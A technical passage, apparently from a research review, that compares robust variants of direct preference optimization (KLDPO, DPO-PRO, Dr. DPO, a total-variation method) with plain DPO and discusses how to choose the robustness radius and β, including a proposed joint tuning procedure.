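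KLDPO may therefore have preserved skills that the original model already had. Checking this would require the scores of the untuned Instruct models, which the leaderboard tables don't include. If an untuned 8B model scores about 0.75 on IFEval, KLDPO avoided the damage on that benchmark but didn't improve on the original model.

A low β could cause such damage because it does little to slow the model's movement away from the reference. In plain DPO, the gradient weight on a pair is proportional to σ(−βh), where h is the log-ratio margin. When h reaches 50 nats, the weight is still 76 percent of its value at h = 0 if β = 0.01, whereas it would be about 1 percent if β = 0.1.

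KLDPO slows training in another way. If a batch contains the same pair with h = 50 at β = 0.01 and another pair with h = 0, then at τ = 0.01 the first pair has less than a billionth of the second's weight, so KLDPO stops increasing its margin. At τ = 0.1 it still has 11 percent of the second's weight. At the smaller τ, easy pairs stop moving the model away from the reference, as they would at a larger β. This happens only while the batch contains harder pairs, because if all the margins grow together, the weights remain equal.

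The effective β is only a rough guide to these runs, because with deterministic labels neither method has a finite optimal margin. Scores still rise with the effective β over much of its range. On the 1B model, the IFEval score rises from 0.48 to 0.53 to 0.56 as the effective β increases from 0.01 to 0.11 to 0.21. On the 8B model, the IFEval score is slightly lower at an effective β of 2.01 than at 1.01.

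The obvious baseline for each KLDPO run would be plain DPO at the same effective β. This would take only five more training runs, at β = 0.11 and 0.21 for the 1B model, 2.01 for the 3B model, and 1.01 and 2.01 for the 8B model. Without them, the leaderboard results show only that KLDPO is better than plain DPO trained at β = 0.01, which may be a poor value for it.

### DPO-PRO

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* varies the radius and the noise level but not β. On UltraFeedback, one epoch of preference training followed two epochs of supervised fine-tuning. These are the win rates in percent, first by a reward model and then by GPT-4o-mini:

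| Method | No noise | Low noise (0.3) | High noise (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 / 41.7 | 27.7 / 33.3 | 23.2 / 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

In the reward model scores, a small radius is best without noise and a large one is best under high noise. The GPT-4o-mini scores rank the radii differently under high noise, with ρ = 0.1 the lowest of the three DPO-PRO settings. A developer who doesn't know the noise level would have to choose one radius. With ρ = 0.03, DPO-PRO beats plain DPO in three of the six comparisons and loses the other three.

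Reporting the best of three radii also gives DPO-PRO three attempts at a high score, while plain DPO, run at a single β, gets one. If scores vary by chance between runs, the best of three will usually beat a single run even when the methods are equally good.

The second task, writing reward functions for health workers' phone calls, used a Llama 3 8B model with ρ = 0.1 and the same β. Adding a low level of noise raised DPO-PRO's win rate by 29 points and Dr. DPO's by 15, while plain DPO's fell by 10.

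At that noise level, every preference probability falls between 0.3 and 0.7, and with ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO's optimal margin is zero across most of that range. The optimal margin is nonzero only for pairs on which at least nine of the language-model judge's ten answers agreed. For a unanimous pair, it is 0.22 with DPO-PRO and 0.85 with plain DPO. Plain DPO would match DPO-PRO's log-ratio margin on the unanimous pairs at β = 0.96.

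But shrinkage does not explain the whole pattern. If smaller margins always helped on this task, the noise should have helped plain DPO too, because it also shrinks plain DPO's margins. Chance may account for much of the variation, since the dataset has only 190 prompts. Each win rate would have a standard error of about 3.6 points if the evaluation used all of them, and more if it used a smaller held-out set.

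The paper also compares two sample outputs. When asked to favor both young and elderly people, the plain DPO model added bonuses for low education and low income. The DPO-PRO model left out the income bonus but kept the one for education. The paper presents this as caution when preferences are ambiguous, though a model trained at a larger β might also have stayed closer to simple reward functions.

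### The total-variation method

In each batch, the adversary in Mandal and colleagues' method moves a weight of ρ from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. That pair therefore has more than 40 percent of the total weight at ρ = 0.4 and all of it at ρ = 1.

This makes β and the radius ρ easier to separate than in KLDPO. The adversary's weights depend only on the order of the losses, and β doesn't change that order, because a pair with a smaller log-ratio margin h always has a higher loss. For fixed margins, a given ρ therefore produces the same weights at every β.

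Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it on Unified-Feedback and tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset. They also tested it on HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on MT-Bench, which consists of varied questions.

| Radius ρ | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 60.9 ± 0.02 | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 61.1 ± 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 ± 0.02 | 68.9 ± 0.2 | 61.9 ± 0.07 |
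| 0.2 | 61.7 ± 0.02 | 69.0 ± 0.0 | 62.5 ± 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.6 | 64.4 ± 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 ± 0.2 | 69.3 ± 0.3 | 64.1 ± 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 70.6 ± 0.4 | 63.5 ± 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 2.6 | 62.5 ± 0.5 |

Surprisingly, in the first column, where the test data resemble the training data, the score rises with every increase in the radius and is highest when each update uses only the hardest pair in the batch. If plain DPO had already learned what it could from this dataset, guarding against other distributions should not have improved performance on the training distribution. The plain DPO run was therefore probably undrertrained or used an unsuitable β or learning rate. Hard pairs produce larger gradients, so concentrating on them can speed up a run that has not converged. A higher learning rate or a second epoch might do the same without an ambiguity set.

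The results on the other two datasets only partly fit this explanation. MT-Bench scores peak at ρ = 0.4, while HHH Alignment improves clearly only at 0.8, then drops by six points at 1.0. The best ρ differs between the two datasets, and one can identify it only by looking at the test scores.

The same method gave different results when Mandal and colleagues used it to train separate reward models on the same data. The average score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 72.3 to 72.9 at ρ = 0.2, a difference within the reported error. It then fell to 61.0 at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4 at ρ = 1.0. Very strong reweighting made the reward models much worse, although it improved DPO on familiar data. The difference may arise partly because the reward models have no reference model or β to restrain them. Varying β at each radius would test this.

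### An experiment to separate robustness from a larger β

The existing studies vary either the robustness setting or β while holding the other fixed. A full grid experiment would vary both and compare models that have moved equally far from the reference model. The emotion task of Xu and colleagues suits a first version, because GPT-2 takes little compute to train and the true reward is known for every mixture.

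The grid could combine β values of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 with KL radii of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. At each step, the program should solve for the temperature τ that gives the chosen radius, since a fixed τ would make the reweighting weaker when β is small. Radii above 0.03 would be unhelpful on this task. A reward difference of 0.8, as in the two-completion example, implies a preference probability of only 0.69. If every pair were like this, a radius of 0.08 would make the reference model the best policy.

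Plain DPO should be run over a wider range of β than the robust method. At a radius of 0.03, the effective β in this example is 2.7 times the nominal β, so the plain runs should include β = 3. That makes 17 settings in total.

The comparison would then have three steps:

1. Save several checkpoints from every run, sample responses to held-out prompts from each, and estimate its KL divergence from the reference model as the average of log(π_θ/π_ref).
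2. For each mixture of anger and fear, plot the average reward of the plain DPO checkpoints against their KL divergence. The upper edge of these points shows the best reward that plain DPO can reach at a given distance, using any β and any stopping time.
3. Place the robust checkpoints on the same plots.

If robustness only shrinks the margins, the robust checkpoints will lie on or below the plain DPO edge for every mixture. If it has an effect that β cannot produce, they will lie above the edge on the shifted mixtures, though perhaps do somewhat worse on the training mixture. Wu and colleagues already plot reward against KL for plain DPO on IMDB, so this kind of comparison requires no new measurements.

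Each setting needs repeated runs. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across random seeds, four runs per setting, each with a different seed, would be enough to detect a true difference of two points about 80 percent of the time. The whole grid would then take 68 runs. The researchers should choose the settings to compare using one group of seeds and report the difference measured on another, since the best of 12 robust settings will look good partly by chance.

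Another control would test whether it matters which pairs receive more weight. It would randomly shuffle the robust weights among the pairs in each batch. The effective sample size would stay the same, but the hard pairs would no longer receive more weight than the others. If these runs did as well as runs with the usual weights, the gain could not come from protecting poorly fitted preferences.

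The emotion task alone would not be enough, because theory predicts little benefit from KLDPO there beyond shrinkage. The prompts don't reveal whether the reader wants anger or fear, so no reweighting of the training pairs can make the model serve both. A second dataset should include a minority group that the model can recognize from the prompt but that plain DPO fits poorly. A third could be Anthropic HH with 40 percent of labels flipped, with Dr. DPO as the robust method. The grid would show whether Dr. DPO is still more accurate there than plain DPO at its best β.

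## How can both be chosen without data from the shifted population?

The usual way to choose settings, training several models and keeping the one that does best on held-out data, works poorly for robust DPO. Held-out pairs from the training distribution measure average performance, but robustness is meant to improve the worst case. Developers rarely have pairs from the people who will use the model, so each selection rule below relies on an assumption about the shift instead.

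### Why ordinary validation fails

Plain DPO minimizes the average loss on the training distribution, so given enough data and a flexible model, no robust setting can have a lower average loss on held-out pairs from that distribution. In the example with 80 percent agreement, the held-out loss is 0.500 for plain DPO and 0.544 for KLDPO at τ = 1, so validation favors plain DPO. If future users were evenly split, the loss would be 0.916 for plain DPO and 0.752 for KLDPO, but this can't be measured on the held-out pairs. Both models also have the same preference accuracy, because in this example KLDPO changes only the size of the margins.

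The held-out DPO loss is also a poor guide to β. It is the same for every β at the idealized optimum, and in a short run it mostly reflects how fast training has progressed at each β. To choose β, developers need to sample responses, have people or a judge model score them, and measure the KL divergence from the reference model.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, found the same problem outside language models. They chose a portfolio of ten assets from only 50 monthly returns, which left plenty of uncertainty to guard against. Even so, every level of robustness lowered the estimated average utility on new data, so tuning on that average would have selected no robustness. In a second example, logistic regression on 569 breast cancer records, the best robust setting improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1 percent.

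Validation can also select too much robustness. In the experiments of Mandal and colleagues, the largest radius performed best on held-out pairs from the training dataset but worst on HHH Alignment.

Selecting on the shifted population avoids these errors, but a developer doesn't have data from that population. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data*, Leung, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a KL ambiguity set to learn doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They combined real patient records with simulated doses and outcomes, trained on 1,983 patients aged 10 to 69, and tested on 1,323 patients over 70. The average outcome was 6.38 without robustness, 6.45 at a radius of 0.4 and 6.35 at 0.7. A developer without the older patients' results couldn't tell that 0.4 did best, and even in those results its lead is less than twice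 the standard error of either average. Leung and colleagues leave the choice of radius to future work.

### Selection rules from domain generalization

Research on domain generalization faces the same difficulty. Its methods train on data from several known domains, such as different hospitals, and must then perform well in an unseen one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and calls any algorithm without a selection method incomplete. KLDPO is incomplete by this standard, since Xu and colleagues give no rule for choosing its temperature.

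They describe three selection methods:

- Training-domain validation holds out part of each known domain and pools the held-out parts. It assumes that the training and test data have similar distributions.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains without one domain, tests on that domain and repeats this for every domain. The settings with the best average go into a final run on all domains. This method assumes that the known and future domains come from a common distribution over domains.
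- Test-domain validation selects on data from the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to compare algorithms. To limit the advantage, they allowed 20 queries per algorithm and no early stopping.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" tested nine algorithms, including group DRO, on seven image datasets and trained 45,900 networks. It tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm. It repeated the whole study three times with new combinations, so the error bars include random variation from the choice of settings as well as from training.

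Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best published results. On the PACS dataset, its average accuracy was 85.7 percent, compared with 84.5 for the best earlier method, though part of this gain may come from using larger networks. A new robust DPO method can likewise appear to help when the baseline only needed better settings. The parallel is limited because the domains in six of the seven datasets change the images but probably not the correct labels. Only Colored MNIST changes the relation between images and labels, which is the kind of shift a change in preferences would cause.

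### A radius that covers sampling error

A training set is a sample, so its average loss differs from the population average by chance. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) chooses the size of a divergence ball so that the coverage of the confidence interval for the optimal value approaches the intended level as the sample grows.

For a KL ball, the size follows from a short calculation. The worst-case loss is about √(2ρ·Var(ℓ)) above the average, while the upper end of an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is 1.96·√(Var(ℓ)/n) above it. The two are equal when

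ρ = 1.96²/(2n) = 3.84/(2n).

The variance cancels, so the radius depends only on the number of pairs, n. The matching temperature is the standard deviation of the losses times √(n/3.84). For 10,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.45, the radius ρ is about 0.00019 and the temperature τ is about 23. At the idealized optimum, this temperature has the same effect as raising β by 4 percent. In their leaderboard runs, Xu and colleagues used temperatures 230 to 4,600 times lower.

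The formula assumes independent pairs, but one annotator usually labels many of them. Suppose 100 annotators each label 100 pairs, and losses from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05. The 10,000 pairs then determine the average loss about as precisely as 1,680 independent pairs would. With this smaller effective sample, the radius rises to 0.0011 and the temperature falls to about 9.

Even with this correction, the rule doesn't account for any real difference between annotators and users. Its radius shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but collecting more labels from the same people doesn't make them more like the users. Covering a shift that raises a group's share from 10 to 30 percent requires a radius of about 0.15 nats, which the formula gives only for a dataset of about a dozen pairs. Leung and colleagues suggest a similar asymptotic argument as a guide, but for their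 1,983 patients the formula above gives a radius of 0.001, about 400 times smaller than the one that performed best.

Gotoh and colleagues also object to fixed confidence levels because they see no reason to expect good performance on new data from levels such as 90 or 95 percent, which developers choose without considering the data or the objective. In their portfolio example, the usual levels produced overly conservative solutions. With 50 observations, 3.84/(2n) is 0.038, or 200 times its value for 10,000 pairs. The same rule can therefore be too cautious for a small sample and have almost no effect on a large one.

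The idea suits DPO-PRO better because its adversary changes only the label probability of each pair. If k independent votes give an estimate q, its variance is q(1 − q)/k. A chi-squared radius of 1/k therefore corresponds to one standard error, and 3.84/k to an approximate 95 percent interval. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* uses ten judge votes per pair in its public-health task, and its chosen radius of 0.1 happens to correspond to one standard error. A 95 percent interval would need a radius of 0.384, and every pair with q between 0.24 and 0.76 would then have an optimal margin of zero. Either interval covers only the judge's inconsistency between votes, not the possibility that health workers disagree with the judge's average opinion.

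### Held-out groups as stand-ins for the shift

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation can work for preference data if the records show who labelled each pair, on what topic, or when. A developer removes one group, trains on the rest with each combination of β and ρ, and tests on the removed group. The procedure assumes that future users differ from the known groups about as much as those groups differ from one another. It fails when the groups share something that the users lack. For example, if one contractor recruited and instructed all the annotators, testing on a held-out group of them provides little evidence about people who never saw the instructions.

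The type of group held out determines which shift the test simulates. Held-out annotators mainly change the labels, held-out topics change the prompts, and held-out time periods may change both. As shown earlier, reweighting the prompts doesn't move the optimum of a model that can fit every pair, so if robustness helps on held-out topics, that suggests the model can't fit them all.

With few groups, the results are noisy. If the gain from robustness has a standard deviation of 3 points across five groups, the average gain must exceed 3.7 points for a 95 percent confidence interval to exclude zero. Averaging can also hide a large loss in one group. Selecting by the worst group better fits the purpose of robust training, but the choice then depends on that group's data alone.

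Comparing models by their DPO loss can also mislead, because the loss can differ between identical policies when it is computed with each run's own β. For example, KLDPO at β = 0.1 and τ = 1 has the same idealized optimum as plain DPO at β = 0.2. On a held-out group with only 60 percent agreement, the loss is 0.683 for the KLDPO run and 0.778 for the plain run, because the plain run's loss multiplies the same log-ratio margins by a β twice as large. Evaluating both runs at β = 0.1 removes the difference. Developers can test the models more directly by asking members of the held-out group to compare sampled responses, or by scoring the responses with a reward model fitted to that group's labels.

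If a dataset has no group information, a developer could tune on another dataset that does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a similar suggestion by Krueger and colleagues and note that it depends on how closely related the datasets are. The developer should carry over the radius instead of the temperature, because the spread of the losses may differ between the two datasets.

### Divergences between known groups

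A developer could instead measure how far each known group lies from the pooled data and set ρ to the largest distance. If a group supplies a share s of the pool, its KL divergence from the pool can't exceed log(1/s), whatever its members prefer, so the limit for a group that supplies 10 percent of the pairs is 2.3 nats. The developer can get a tighter estimate by using a classifier to predict the probability that each of the group's records belongs to the group, dividing that probability by s, and averaging the logarithm of the result over those records.

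However, the adversary can use this radius for a different shift from the one the developer measured. Suppose the measured shift is again a rise in one group's share from 10 to 30 percent. In a dataset with 80 percent agreement on every pair, a KL adversary can use the same 0.15 nats to lower that agreement to about 55 percent. The effective β then rises about sixfold, even if the groups agree about every pair and differ only in what they ask. Methods that reweight only the group shares avoid this problem.

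A group's distance from the pool is easier to interpret when the group disagrees about the labels. For example, a group with 60 percent agreement is 0.105 nats from a pool with 80 percent agreement. With that radius, KLDPO learns the same margins as plain DPO would if everyone had the group's preferences, and its effective β is 3.4β. But a group that reverses the majority's preference is 0.83 nats away. All margins reach zero at a radius of 0.22 nats, so a radius large enough to include this group leaves the model identical to the reference.

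The warfarin experiment gives another reason for doubt. The training and test patients have no ages in common, so if age is an input, no finite KL radius includes the test population. Yet the policy with a radius of 0.4 did slightly better than the non-robust policy. The most useful radius may therefore be much smaller than the distance to the new population.

### Average performance against sensitivity

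Gotoh and colleagues propose choosing the level of robustness from a curve that shows the mean and variance of the reward on new data at each setting. They estimate both with resampling methods such as the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original one. Low variance matters because the average of widely spread rewards can change a lot when the population changes. Their robustness parameter δ corresponds to 1/τ. They prove that, for small δ, the reduction in variance is almost an order of magnitude larger than the change in the mean.

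In the portfolio example, δ = 3 cut the variance by 42 percent and the average utility by only 0.07 percent. On the breast cancer data, δ = 0.4 gave about the same average log-likelihood as ordinary training, with almost 40 percent less variance. KLDPO behaves similarly in the example with 80 percent agreement. Lowering τ from infinity to 10 raises the mean loss by 0.3 percent and cuts its variance by 17 percent. At τ = 1 the mean is 9 percent higher and the variance 75 percent lower. The developer has to decide how much of an increase in mean loss to accept for a lower variance.

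The theory requires a strictly concave reward. DPO meets this condition, except for strictness, when the policy is log-linear, but not when it is a neural network. The method also takes a lot of compute for language models, because each bootstrap sample requires a training run, and Gotoh and colleagues used 25 and 50 samples in their two examples. A developer could measure the mean and variance on held-out pairs after a single run, but this would miss the variation caused by the training sample.

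For DPO, a low variance may also mean that the model has learned very little. The reference model has a loss of log 2 on every pair, so its loss variance is zero. Plain DPO at 1.1β has the same idealized optimum as KLDPO at τ = 10, and if both losses are computed with the original β, they lie at the same point on the curve. The curve can therefore help in deciding how much to shrink the margins, but not whether to do so through ρ or β.

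Another approach that Gotoh and colleagues describe is to set a target for the worst-case loss and take the largest radius that still meets it. In DPO the target must be below log 2, because the reference model has a loss of log 2 in every population. With 80 percent agreement, a target of 0.673 gives a radius of 0.105. The developer doesn't have to predict the shift, but can't tell from the target whether the actual shift lies within the radius.

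### Fixed defaults

Wu and colleagues write that their default of β′ = 1 for Dr. DPO typically gives stable improvements without intensive tuning. They propose this default after comparing preference accuracy at several values of β′ on Anthropic HH, which they also use for their main comparisons. They acknowledge that β′ may be sensitive to the data and task and that other applications may require a search. They hope to develop versions that adjust the robustness automatically during training.

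They also suggest that their error bound can guide the choice, because a smaller β′ requires more data. But the published formula can't give a sample size for DPO, because one of its factors is the upper limit of the log-likelihood, which is zero for DPO.

A default radius may not suit every task either. Jin and colleagues used the same KL radius for mathematics and programming without explaining the choice. In programming, their KL method scored 2.4 points below its non-robust baseline on HumanEval and 2.7 points above it on LiveCodeBench. The supervised model had the same LiveCodeBench score as the robust model, so robustness may only have prevented a loss that the baseline suffered during reinforcement learning.

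### Targets for effective sample size and KL

A developer can also choose the temperature in each batch so that the effective sample size is a fixed fraction of the batch. If the weights average one, this fraction equals 1/(1 + Var(w)), where w is the weight of a pair. When the reweighting is mild, a temperature of three times the standard deviation of the losses gives an effective sample size of about 90 percent of the batch. Fixing the fraction keeps the strength of the reweighting roughly constant when β changes, but the developer still has to decide how strong the reweighting should be.

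The next table compares several of these rules for a dataset with 80 percent agreement on every pair. The worst-case agreement is the lowest the adversary can produce within the radius.

| Basis for the radius | Radius (nats) | Worst-case agreement | Effective β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error with 10,000 independent pairs | 0.00019 | 79% | 1.04β |
| Effective sample size of 90 percent | 0.049 | 67% | 2β |
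| A group with 60 percent agreement | 0.105 | 60% | 3.4β |
| A group's share rising from 10 to 30 percent | 0.15 | 55% | about 6β |
| A group with the opposite preference | 0.83 | 50% or lower | no finite value |

The radii range from having almost no effect to stopping learning, so a developer should decide which kind of shift to guard against before choosing a rule.

For β, the corresponding target is a limit on the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. This assumes that the reference model is good and that the risk grows as the trained model moves further from it. Developers can partly check the assumption by sampling responses from models at several distances from the reference and having people judge them. If the reference model is poor, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments with damaged supervised data, a tight limit prevents the trained model from improving.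 A limit from one task may also be wrong for another, because KL accumulates over the tokens of a response, so longer answers tend to have larger values.

### Learned radii

In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trained a network to predict a new radius for each trading day. The task was to choose a portfolio from 20 stocks, using a Wasserstein ambiguity set around a forecast of the next day's returns. The training objective included the loss from the resulting portfolio, a penalty on the size of the radius, and a calibration loss that aimed for a radius larger than the forecast error on 90 percent of days.

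Over 515 test days, the learned radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius tuned on validation data. The annual return was slightly lower, at 26.3 percent instead of 27.5, and the worst month was slightly better. The learned radius covered the forecast error on only 76 percent of days. Without the calibration loss, the radius shrank until it never covered the error, and the portfolio lost money. DPO would have the same problem if a developer tried to learn ρ by minimizing the robust loss, because a smaller ambiguity set can only lower the worst-case loss.

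Computing the calibration loss requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. Stock prices provide outcomes every day, but preference training has no such regular feedback. The closest equivalent would be a long series of labelled batches. With 24 monthly batches, a developer could find the smallest radius that would have covered each of the 23 month-to-month changes. The second-largest of these radii would cover the next change with at least 90 percent probability, if future changes resemble past ones. This method would still measure changes among annotators over time, and the gap between annotators and users could be larger.

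### A joint tuning procedure

The following procedure combines several of these rules. It requires records that identify groups of annotators, uses some groups for tuning, and reserves others for a final comparison.

1. Train plain DPO at β = 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and save several checkpoints from each run. Discard checkpoints beyond the KL limit, and choose the β and stopping time that do best on held-out tuning groups.
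2. At that β, train with radii of 0.01 and 0.03, solving for τ over the whole batch at every step. A simpler alternative is to set τ to about 7 or 4 times the standard deviation of the losses, which gives roughly the same two radii. If there are several labels per pair, use them to check that both radii are well below the level at which all margins vanish.
3. Adjust β in each robust run until its KL divergence from the reference model matches that of the chosen plain run. Then select the radius that does best on the held-out tuning groups.
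4. Train the selected plain and robust versions on all the tuning groups with four random seeds each, and compare them on the reserved groups. Keep the robustness setting only if its advantage is larger than the variation between seeds and between groups.

With a single split of the tuning groups, this takes about 16 runs: four in the first step, two in the second, at least two in the third and eight in the last. Leaving out each of five tuning groups in turn would raise the total to about 48.

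The third step usually means lowering β, because KLDPO shrinks the margins. With 80 percent agreement and an original β of 0.1, the idealized adjustment lowers β to 0.076 at a radius of 0.01 and to 0.06 at a radius of 0.03. If the developer fixed τ instead of the radius, they would have to retune τ after each change in β.

This step also tests whether robustness has any effect that changing β alone cannot produce. If the matched runs have nearly the same margins on held-out pairs, KLDPO has only rescaled the preferences, and the developer can drop the radius. If their margins differ, the comparison on the reserved groups shows whether the difference is an improvement.

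Researchers have tested parts of this procedure separately. Wu and colleagues compared values of β for plain DPO, but without a KL limit or held-out groups. They also didn't adjust β to give Dr. DPO and plain DPO the same KL divergence. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested selection on held-out domains with image classifiers.

Jin and colleagues solved for the temperature at a fixed radius in reinforcement learning rather than DPO. Their settings show why the third step is needed. On the mathematics task, the robust runs started with a KL coefficient of 0.005 and the plain baseline with 0.01. The robust models therefore had a weaker initial penalty for moving away from the reference model, which could account for part of their advantage.

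None of the studies discussed here carries out all four steps. A developer without group labels can complete only part of the procedure, because they can use ordinary held-out pairs to measure how much robustness reduces performance on familiar data, but not whether it helps new users.
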